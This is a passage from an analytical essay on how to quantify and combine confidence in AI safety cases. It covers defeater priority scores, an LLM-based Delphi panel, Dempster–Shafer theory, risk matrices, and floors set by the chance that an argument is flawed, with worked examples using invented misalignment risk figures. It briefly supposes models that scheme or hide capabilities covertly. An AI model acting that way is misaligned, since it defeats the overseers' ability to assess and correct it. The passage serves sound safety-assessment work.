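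Developers are badly placed to find the defeaters in their own safety case because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team challenge its own work first, and that colleagues outside the team and then external reviewers do the same. They compare this to a court, where the biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. The comparison is a little optimistic, since external reviewers usually have less time and information than the developer. Still, Barrett and colleagues cite an example in which external reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

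There may be too many defeaters to investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues first deal with any that threaten the logic of the argument or would require major changes, and rank the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in overall confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort of investigating it

Each term can have its own weight. With equal weights and invented inputs, the slow-detection defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38, and the shutdown defeater scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85. Adding the first two terms is questionable, because a defeater that is almost certainly right but hardly matters can outrank a less likely one that would invalidate the safety case. Multiplying those two terms would avoid this.

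### Getting the numbers from experts

Assessors have no test that could give a probability for some claims, such as the claim that executives would switch off a profitable system. They have to ask people for forecasts instead. In the Delphi method, panel members give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

Barrett and colleagues had no human panel available, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 expert roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They collected estimates in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted toward instances whose answers had changed less between rounds.

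They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers, which the forecasting site Metaculus had posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and better calibrated, meaning they came closer to how often the events happened. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

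The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to be right. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, about models scheming, 19%. Over ten repetitions, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This is weaker support for the method than it seems. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated overall while knowing nothing about any particular question, and the panel's estimates for seven different doubts were nearly identical. Fifty instances of one model are also likely to make the same errors. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence would be repeatable too. Nor can anyone check the panel's figure of 71% for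 the defeater "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", because it has no definite answer, unlike the Metaculus questions. Newer models might forecast better, but nobody could check their estimates for such defeaters either. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from AI.

One advantage of the method is that other people can rerun it and see exactly what information the panel had, which they usually can't do with a developer's in-house judgement that something is "unlikely".

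### How far to trust the numbers

Barrett and colleagues assigned invented probabilities to their seven-day argument, giving the three main claims 60%, 90% and 80%, and the side-claims between 70% and 90%. Overall confidence came to about 17%. Refuting the slow-detection defeater raised it to 25%, while refuting the shutdown defeater raised it to only 20%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

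They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about an uncertain future, and a complete safety case would have many more parts. The result depends on assuming that the parts are independent and that all of them must hold. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending this way of combining claims for general use, because it gives very low values almost regardless of the argument. But using a different formula would not supply the missing evidence for 99.3%.

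Safety engineers are also sceptical of quantifying confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. They conclude that the numbers are most useful for comparing versions of an argument or deciding which doubt to work on next, and that an absolute figure for the top-level claim isn't yet trustworthy. This seems right for a figure such as 17%, but it doesn't justify leaving out numbers altogether.

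### Alternatives to a single probability

An assessor might say 50% because the evidence on both sides is strong and evenly balanced, or because there is no evidence. Several methods are meant to distinguish these cases.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose that, based on the evidence, an assessor assigns 60% of their belief to a claim being true and 10% to it being false, and leaves 30% uncommitted. The "belief" in the claim is 60%, and its "plausibility" is 90%, which is 100% minus the 10% assigned to it being false. The 30-point gap between the two shows how much the assessor doesn't know.

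Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, expresses the same idea as three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. In its standard form, the numbers can come from counts of favourable results (r) and unfavourable ones (s):

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With 8 favourable results and 2 unfavourable ones, belief is 0.67 and uncertainty is 0.17. With 800 and 200, belief rises to 0.80 and uncertainty falls almost to zero, although the proportion of favourable results is the same. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes software that applies a related method to defeaters. For example, it labels a claim 15/29 if assessors have ruled out 15 of its 29 defeaters. Counting is simple, but it gives trivial and fatal defeaters the same weight, and a developer could improve the score by listing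 many defeaters that are easy to dismiss.

Dempster–Shafer theory can give implausible results when sources conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that cause A explains a failure and gives 1% to cause B, while another is 99% sure of cause C and also gives 1% to B. The original rule for combining their answers discards every contradictory pair. Only B is left, so the rule gives it 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Other researchers have proposed so many replacement rules that Bloomfield and Rushby consider the matter unsettled. They find these methods plausible for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning built on it, because the methods assess the argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

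The uncommitted share is worth publishing in a risk report even if the developer never uses the combination rules. For example, Anthropic's "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons would be much clearer if readers could see that, say, 30% of the assessor's belief was uncommitted. To make a decision, the developer would still have to account for that share, and the cautious choice is to count it as doubt.

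### Testing the methods on extreme cases

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others, and most of the rest used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory. The usual evidence for a technique was an example in which it gave a sensible answer. The researchers tried to reproduce each example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answer stayed sensible. They published the work as a NASA report and, in 2017, as a journal article.

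They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. The other three can't be counted as passing, because two had no worked example to start from and the third's example wasn't suited to the test.

One Dempster–Shafer technique gave a support score of 0.801 to an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable. The score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable, because the favourable evidence on the other hazards masked the change. When they described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or how well the evidence covered it, the score dropped to 0.079.

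A technique based on Bayesian networks gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 85% sure they had considered every hazard, and still gave 86.4% when they were only 0.1% sure. Another technique could give very high confidence to a safety record compiled by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its questionnaire covered whether information on their competence existed, not whether they were competent.

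AI risk reports could easily have the same faults. If Anthropic averaged its confidence over the eight pathways in its August report, strong evidence on seven could hide a serious problem with the eighth, and splitting one of the safer pathways in two would raise the average without reducing any risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids most of these results, because assessors don't calculate anything until they have judged every claim true and dealt with the defeaters. Strong evidence against one hazard claim would stop the process. Their new method also multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence that the hazard list is complete, so 90% in the claims and 85% in the list give 76.5%. They dismiss the example with merged or divided hazards as contrived, saying that a good argument has natural divisions.

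The reply answers the specific counterexamples, but partly by leaving the hardest judgements to people before the calculation starts. It also doesn't show that the resulting numbers are accurate, which is the evidence Graydon and Holloway wanted. They suggested checking whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. No one can run the accident check on AI catastrophes. Developers could do the other two now, by giving the same evidence to several separate teams and publishing the spread of their answers.

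### Presenting confidence to executives

The people who decide whether to release a model may have little time and no technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence and argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence, with a short written explanation. They use "scientific agreement" to mean that reviewers with different incentives, including outside parties, have examined the case thoroughly. Numerical confidence is low in their example chart. They think this is realistic for the methods they tried, and they expect an executive to question it.

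An evaluator can add a signed statement explaining why the judgement is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance of harm (for example, 10%) rather than the chance of no harm (90%), because people tend to take more risks when they see the positive version. They also favour a curve showing the whole range of possible harm, although their own analysis could not produce one. They recommend testing any chart on its intended readers before relying on it.

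When a claim is based on a search that found nothing, the chart should also include the search's estimated sensitivity and how the assessors arrived at it. Otherwise, an executive who reads "no evidence of misalignment" cannot tell whether the remaining probability is closer to 0.4% or 1.4%.

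## Combining the claims into one estimate

Once every claim has a probability, an assessor can calculate how likely the whole argument is to hold and, separately, how much risk the models pose. If there is a 66% chance that every claim in a safety case is true, there is a 34% chance that at least one is false. That doesn't mean there is a 34% chance of catastrophe, since the models may be fairly safe even if part of the argument is wrong.

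### Claims that must all hold

If an argument needs eight claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each, then each claim is false in five of 100 equally likely situations. If no two claims are ever false in the same situation, the argument fails in 40 situations and holds in 60. If all eight claims are false in the same five situations, the argument holds in 95.

Overall confidence therefore lies between 60% and 95%. If the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the assessor's confidence in the others, the assessor can multiply the confidences to get about 66% (0.95^8).

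The lower limit of 60% comes from the sum-of-doubts rule, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. Total doubt is at most the sum of the doubts in the separate claims, however the claims depend on one another. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, recommends multiplying the confidences when the claims are independent and together prove the conclusion. When the claims fall short of proving it, the manifesto recommends the sum of doubts, which it calls sound but often highly conservative. The assessor should then also add a doubt for the gap in the reasoning, because all the claims could be true and the conclusion still false.

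The two rules give nearly the same answer only when the doubts are small. For example, the 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues required for each of seven parts is the same under either rule. With seven claims at 80%, however, multiplying gives 21%, while the doubts add up to 140%, so the sum guarantees nothing.

Under both rules, one weak claim limits confidence in the whole argument. If confidence is 99% in each of seven claims and 60% in an eighth, the product is about 56%. Raising confidence in the seven strong claims to 99.9% brings the product only to 60%, while raising confidence in the weak one to 70% brings it to 65%. *Assurance 2.0* calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon for this reason and advises aiming for roughly the same high confidence in every claim.

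An assessor can multiply the probabilities of an argument's steps without assuming independence if each step is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have held. The product is then exactly the probability that all the steps hold. Anthropic's argument that safeguards would prevent reversible harm, for example, had four steps, from a model needing many attempts to the company preventing the harm. If each step were 80% likely given the earlier ones, the product would be 41%, so an argument with four "likely" steps can have a conclusion that is more likely false than true.

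The chance of failure is much lower when any one of several arguments would be enough to support a claim. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each with a 20% chance of failing, have only a 4% chance of both failing. Barrett and colleagues suggest that using diverse arguments might make high confidence easier to reach. This works only if the arguments don't rely on the same premise, and many of the arguments in Anthropic's August report rely on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

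When claims share a premise, they tend to be true or false together. The chance that they are all true is therefore higher than multiplying their probabilities suggests, and may be close to 95% instead of 66%. But if the premise is false, the risk could be much larger. An assessor who reports only the overall confidence would make the argument look better for having a shared premise. Showing the larger risk requires calculating it as well.

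### Risks that add

Any one route can lead to catastrophe, so the risks from different routes add. Adding probabilities overstates the total very slightly, because it counts twice the cases in which two routes both lead to catastrophe. If eight independent routes each have a yearly probability of 0.05%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.9995^8, or 0.3993%, while the simple sum is 0.4%. On the illustrative scale, where "very low" ends at 0.1% and "low" at 1%, the risk from each route is "very low" but the total is "low".

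No risk can be negative, so the total is at least as large as its largest part and can't deserve a better rating on the same scale. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists monotonicity, which means that a larger risk must never get a smaller value, as one of the basic requirements for any sensible measure of risk. thezvi's objection that a "low" rating in Claim 8 rules out a "very low" total is an application of this requirement.

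The rule applies only if the part and the total share a scale. A developer could reasonably set stricter boundaries for parts than for totals, as aviation regulators did when they divided their allowance for accidents among 100 possible failures. If the boundaries for parts were ten times lower, an engineered risk of 0.05% would be "low" for a part, and a total of 0.09% would still be "very low" for a total. This would reconcile Claim 8 with a "very low" total, but the developer would have to publish both scales, or readers would assume there was only one.

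The total of five parts is also at most five times the largest. If each level on the scale is ten times the one below, up to ten parts can raise the rating by at most one level. Five "very low" risks therefore add up to either "very low" or "low", and we need numbers to tell which. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) quote an international standard on the same problem: a user of a risk matrix can't say how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one.

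### Why "low" times "low" has no value

Multiplying words such as "very low", "low" and "medium" is a worse problem than adding them. These words form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of things but doesn't show how far apart they are. Places in a race work the same way. The runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second or an hour after the winner, and multiplying second place by third place means nothing.

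Engineers often get round this by numbering the words. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a product, they rank severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by the ranks for other factors to get a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that the numbers are only labels, so the product has no meaning either. He lists several numberings in use for the same five words, and the choice among them can reverse the result. Compare danger A, with very low probability and very high harm, with danger B, with low probability and medium harm:

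| Numbers for "very low" to "very high" | Danger A | Danger B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | A |

AI risk reports are mostly about dangers like Danger A. It ranks second under the most obvious numbering, drops out of the ranking if the numbers start at zero, and ranks first if each number is double the one before.

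Adding rank numbers is defensible if each step on every scale stands for the same multiple. The ranks then work like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability on roughly this basis. But the result is very imprecise. If two quantities each lie somewhere in a tenfold band, their product can lie anywhere in a hundredfold range, and the product of three such quantities can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

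This matters for Anthropic's argument about known misalignment, where the probability is close to 1 and the other two factors are both rated "low". If Anthropic had defined a "low" chance of catastrophe before safeguards as 0.1% to 1% a year and a "low" unmitigated fraction as 3% to 30%, the product could be anything from 0.003% to 0.3%, which is "very low" at one end and "low" at the other. To settle the rating, Anthropic would also have to say where in each band its estimate lay.

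Words for confidence have the same problem. *Assurance 2.0* suggests that assessors could agree on rules for combining them, such as "the product of 15 to 25 highs yields medium", but this rule works only for people who already have a number in mind. If "high" means 95%, 15 highs give 46% and 25 give 28%, so "medium" seems fair. If it means 99%, they give 86% and 78%, which most people would still call fairly high.

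### Cox on risk matrices

Assessors usually use a risk matrix to combine claims expressed in words. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes grids with three to eight bands on each axis, defined in words or numbers. Each cell has a rating assigned in advance, which the assessor looks up. The EU's code of practice accepts matrices from AI developers.

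The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox observed that people used matrices in areas from terrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research had checked whether they improved decisions. He also found, by analyzing their mathematics, that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Krisper retells one of his cases, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. An ounce is a negligible hazard, so the first machine gets a "medium" rating, while the 10-pound spill is more severe and gets "high". But five ounces an hour comes to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, so the machine with the better rating leaks more than five times as much as the other.

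Ten pounds of fuel in one place may do more harm than the same amount in small drips, but that is a weak defense of the matrix, which would give the same ratings even if this were false. The case is uncomfortably close to Anthropic's first pathway, half-hearted safety research, where a model might do a negligible amount of damage thousands of times.

Other risk matrices share this fault, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. If risk is probability times severity, points with the same risk lie on a curve, since a lower probability can offset a higher severity. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the curve cuts through cells instead of following their edges. As a result, some points in a cell with a worse rating carry less risk than some points in the better-rated cell beside it.

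Risk matrices become less reliable when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Let the constant be 0.75, and let "high" begin at 0.5 on both axes. An event with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 is "medium", because only its frequency is high, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. An event with 0.375 for both is "low", but its risk is about 0.14. With these figures, every "medium" event carries less risk than every "low" one, so using the matrix to set priorities would be worse than choosing at random. Severe AI incidents are presumably also rarer than mild ones, though not in such an exact relationship.

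Cox also worked out how to design a matrix that avoids the worst errors. He required that every risk with the highest rating be larger than every risk with the lowest, that a small increase in probability or severity never move a risk straight from the lowest rating to the highest, and that equal risks get equal ratings as far as a grid allows. For a grid with three bands on each axis and three ratings, only one arrangement meets these requirements. The row for the lowest probability and the column for the lowest severity get the lowest rating, the cell for the highest probability and severity gets the highest, and the other three cells get the middle rating.

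Giving every event in the lowest probability band the best rating, even one that would kill everyone, is hard to accept for catastrophic risk. This happens because the band starts at zero, so it always includes arbitrarily small risks. A developer could avoid this by starting the lowest band above zero or by using much narrower bands for rare events, but it would need numbers for either.

In practice, the errors may be less common than the theory suggests. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about. The matrix still separated its low from its medium risks correctly, although the "low" category covered a thousandfold range. It made an error only after the researchers added invented infections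 that fitted the trend in the data. It rated two of these "medium", with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, but rated a real virus with a calculated risk of 10 "low".

They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them, whereas Krisper would abandon matrices. He prefers to run simulations like SaferAI's and compare the resulting spread of losses with what the organisation is willing to tolerate. The choice seems easier for misalignment than in a hospital. A matrix is useful when staff must sort hundreds of risks quickly, but a developer has only a handful of terms to combine and months to do it. A developer that can define the bands of a matrix in numbers can multiply those numbers directly.

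### A worked example

The example below splits the total into the same factors as Anthropic's formula, but all the figures are invented. Anthropic's formula measures expected harm, while the illustrative scale measures the yearly probability of a catastrophe of at least a stated size. The middle factor is therefore the yearly chance that the misalignment would cause such a catastrophe without safeguards, and the unmitigated fraction is the share of those catastrophes that safeguards would fail to prevent.

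| Part of the total | Probability that it exists | Yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards | Unmitigated fraction | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| **Covered risk** | | | | **0.0009** |
| Uncovered pathways | | | | 0.0003 |
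| Engineered misalignment | | | | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.0017** |

Covered risk is 0.09% a year, which is "very low" on the illustrative scale. Adding the uncovered pathways and engineered misalignment brings the total to 0.17%, which is "low", even though each of the five parts is "very low" by itself. A developer that analysed only the covered pathways and applied the result to all misalignment would get a better rating than its own figures justified.

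More than half of the covered risk comes from pervasive misalignment, although it has only a 1 in 200 chance of existing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 0.2 probability that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe, the factor for which Anthropic gave no verbal estimate. If that probability were 0.24, covered risk would reach 0.1% and count as "low". No one can estimate the probability precisely enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.24, so an honest developer with these estimates would describe covered risk as on the boundary between "very low" and "low".

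With numbers, we can also see how much an objection matters. If thezvi is completely right to reject Claim 6, the unmitigated fraction for pervasive misalignment is 1 instead of 0.5, and the total risk rises from 0.0017 to 0.0022. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. Giving both kinds the same 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe raises the context-dependent risk tenfold, to 0.002, and the total from 0.0017 to 0.0035.

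With these figures, his doubt about the distinction between the two kinds matters over three times as much as his rejection of Claim 6. Either objection would make covered risk "low", and with both, the total would still be "low", at 0.004. Other inputs could easily change which objection matters more, but a developer and its critics could then argue about the inputs.

### If the shared premise fails

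All of these figures assume that Claim 1 is true. If it is false, both kinds of unknown misalignment become more likely and safeguards become less effective. Say that the probability of pervasive misalignment rises from 0.005 to 0.05, that of context-dependent misalignment rises from 0.05 to 0.2, and all three unmitigated fractions rise to 0.8:

| Part of the total | Calculation if Claim 1 is false | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if Claim 1 is true |
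|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | 1 × 0.002 × 0.8 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.0005 |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.8 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 |
| Uncovered pathways | Unchanged | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Engineered misalignment | Unchanged | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | | **0.0136** | **0.0017** |

The risk is eight times as high if the premise is false, and at 1.36% a year it is "medium". An assessor who gives the premise a 5% chance of being false weights the two totals accordingly:

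0.95 × 0.0017 + 0.05 × 0.0136 = 0.0023

The weighted total is still "low". About 30% of it comes from the 5% chance that the premise is false. If that chance were 11%, it would account for half the total.

Claim 1 is only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", which could mean any probability up to 33% on the climate panel's scale. At 33%, the weighted total would be 0.0056, and it would reach "medium" only if the premise had about a 70% chance of being false. The "low" rating is therefore quite robust to doubts about Claim 1, if the other figures are right.

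A rating of "very low" for covered risk would be far more fragile, becoming "low" if the premise had even a 0.9% chance of being false. This is partly because the invented estimate was already so close to the boundary. But developers whose estimates fall just inside a level are the ones who need to do this calculation, and few people would claim to be 99% sure of what a model can't do covertly.

The assessor has to work out the total for each case before averaging. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying gives 0.0021, which is too low because it treats the factors as if they went wrong independently. The error is small in this example, but assuming independence greatly understates the chance that the factors go wrong together. If the five factors that change were independent, the chance of all five having their worse values at once would be about 3 in 10 million, rather than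 the 1 in 20 that results from their shared premise.

For the same reason, a developer should publish the two totals as well as their average. An executive who reads "Probably 0.17%, with a 5% chance that it is 1.4%" can see that one premise accounts for a chance of "medium" risk and that better evidence about that premise would be valuable. The executive could not infer this from the average of 0.23% alone.

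The example probably understates the risk in places. It leaves the chance of catastrophe before safeguards unchanged when Claim 1 fails, although a model that could hide its actions might well do more damage. It also leaves uncovered and engineered risk unchanged, although Anthropic's arguments for both depend partly on detecting problems. Doubling uncovered and engineered risk in the bad case still gives a weighted total that rounds to 0.0023, while doubling the chances of catastrophe for the three covered kinds would raise it to about 0.0029. Errors in the argument that nobody has identified need a separate adjustment.

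### One estimate, three ratings

The rating for 0.0023, or 0.23% a year, depends on where the boundaries are. The table compares the illustrative scale with two others, one with boundaries ten times lower and one with boundaries ten times higher.

| Scale | "Very low" | "Low" | "Medium" | Rating of 0.23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries ten times lower | Under 0.01% | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 0.1% to just under 1% | Medium |
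| Illustrative scale | Under 0.1% | 0.1% to just under 1% | 1% to just under 10% | Low |
| Boundaries ten times higher | Under 1% | 1% to just under 10% | 10% to just under 100% | Very low |

The highest boundaries look too lenient for catastrophes, since "medium" would include probabilities close to certainty. But a reader who knows only that US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5–20% might well accept "very low" for anything under 1%. The lowest boundaries are closer to what a safety regulator would choose. A yearly probability of 0.23% is more than eleven times the frequency at which HSE proposed to call an industrial accident with 50 deaths intolerable.

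In this example, the boundaries affect the rating much more than the shared premise does. Allowing for the failure of Claim 1 raised the estimate by about a third but didn't change the rating on any of the three scales, while moving the boundaries changed the rating by two levels. The three scales give the three ratings that were in dispute in August, so people who agreed that the risk was 0.23% a year could have given any of them.

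## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The estimate of 0.23% a year allows for a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, but not for mistakes that nobody has identified. For example, the formula might leave something out, or the division into pervasive and context-dependent misalignment might be a poor guide to how models go wrong. Assessors can still estimate how likely the argument is to contain a serious mistake, and how much risk there would be if it did.

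### The formula and its floor

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call it naive to adopt that figure, because it is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

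This follows from the basic rules of probability, so critics can dispute only the inputs. In the paper's example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

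The first term can't be negative, so the total can't be smaller than the second term. The second term therefore sets the lowest risk rating that anyone can justify, however favourable the rest of the argument. If better data reduced the report's estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Even an argument that the catastrophe is impossible only reduces the first term to zero.

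*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* gives an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the physics behind that figure had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were one in a billion, the overall probability of disaster would be at least 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times Mangano's figure.

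The correction matters most when the estimated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues point out that an error term of 0.001 percentage points makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10% but doubles an estimate of 0.001%. A "very low" rating therefore depends much more on the soundness of the argument than a "medium" rating does.

### How often arguments fail

No one has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow figures from other fields.

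| What researchers checked | How often they found errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Journals would retract an estimated 0.1–1% if all papers got the scrutiny that leading journals' papers get |
| Drug doses given in hospitals | About 1–2% |
| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

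These figures are hard to compare. Papers are retracted only when somebody notices a serious flaw, so the retraction rate is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, while many spreadsheet errors are presumably trivial. An assessor could use the table to defend almost any figure from 0.1% upwards, but would find it much harder to defend one in a million.

The paper also divides the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may be inadequate, or the calculation may contain a mistake:

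P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

The hospital figures show errors in calculation. Staff make dosing mistakes despite having every reason to avoid them, so Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation reasonable for risk analysts. Their example of a failed model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on how fast the Earth was losing heat, before anyone knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth.

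In an AI risk report, the arithmetic is short and easy to check. The model (the eight pathways and the formula that adds them up) is less secure, and the theory of how misalignment arises and shows itself is only a few years old. An error in the theory, like Kelvin's, is therefore the most worrying kind for AI developers, and no error rates exist for it.

Safety assessments for particle accelerators have contained flaws too. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found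 a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but any observers would find that their planet had survived, even if the risk were high.

After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, even lower than the original limit. The episode is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but no evidence that the danger is high when they do. The formula has separate terms for the chance that an argument is flawed and the danger if it is, and historical cases often provide evidence only about the first.

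### A limit that needs only one number

Assessors usually find it harder to estimate the risk if an argument is flawed than the chance that it is flawed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid this problem by assuming the worst. They examine a common piece of informal reasoning: an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses feels entitled to treat a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 as certain.

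Let y be the claimed upper limit on the probability of failure, and let x be the engineer's doubt, so that confidence in the claim is 1 − x. The worst case consistent with this has two parts:

1. If the claim is true, the failure probability is as high as the claim allows, which is y. This contributes (1 − x) × y.
2. If the claim is false, the system is certain to fail. This contributes x × 1.

Adding them gives

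probability of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

For the engineer above, x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, so the limit is about 0.01. That is ten times worse than the 1 in 1,000 the engineer wanted to claim. Nearly all of the limit comes from the doubt, so a stronger claim about the system would hardly lower it. To support a limit of 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, the doubt can be at most about 0.0009, so the engineer needs 99.91% confidence.

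The result is the formula from *Probing the Improbable* with the risk if the argument is flawed set to 100%. That is too harsh for most AI risk reports, since a catastrophe isn't certain within the year just because the claim that the yearly risk is below 0.1% is false. On the illustrative scale, where "very low" ends at 0.1% and "low" at 1%, an assessor using the 100% figure would need 99.1% confidence in "very low" to claim "low". If the assessor can justify capping the yearly risk at 10% when the claim is false, about 91% confidence is enough.

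Bishop and colleagues call their limit too conservative to be practical before the system has a record of successful use, but it falls quickly once there is one. An expert who starts out 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005 has to assume a failure probability of about 0.0105, but after 50 uses without a failure the figure is below 0.0006. The limit starts so high because it allows for extreme cases, such as a system that always fails, which a record of success soon rules out.

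Years without a catastrophe give an AI developer weaker evidence of safety. The calculation assumes that past uses were representative of future ones, but developers replace their models every few months and give them more to do, so a 2025 without a catastrophe is mostly evidence about that year's models.

### Finishing the worked example

The estimate so far, 0.0023, is the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance of some other serious flaw, and that the yearly risk would then be 1%:

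0.9 × 0.0023 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0031

This is still "low". If the yearly risk would be 10% instead, the result is "medium":

0.9 × 0.0023 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0121

In the second case, the floor alone is 0.01, which is where "medium" begins, so the developer couldn't get a better rating even by reducing the argued risk to zero. In the first case, the floor is 0.001, so "low" is achievable but "very low" isn't. For a "very low" rating, the product of the two inputs must be under 0.001, and the argued risk must fit within what remains.

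The next table gives the best rating that the floor permits for other inputs, all of them invented.

| Chance of a serious flaw | 1% yearly risk if flawed | 10% yearly risk if flawed | 50% yearly risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Very low | Low | Low |
| 5% | Very low | Low | Medium |
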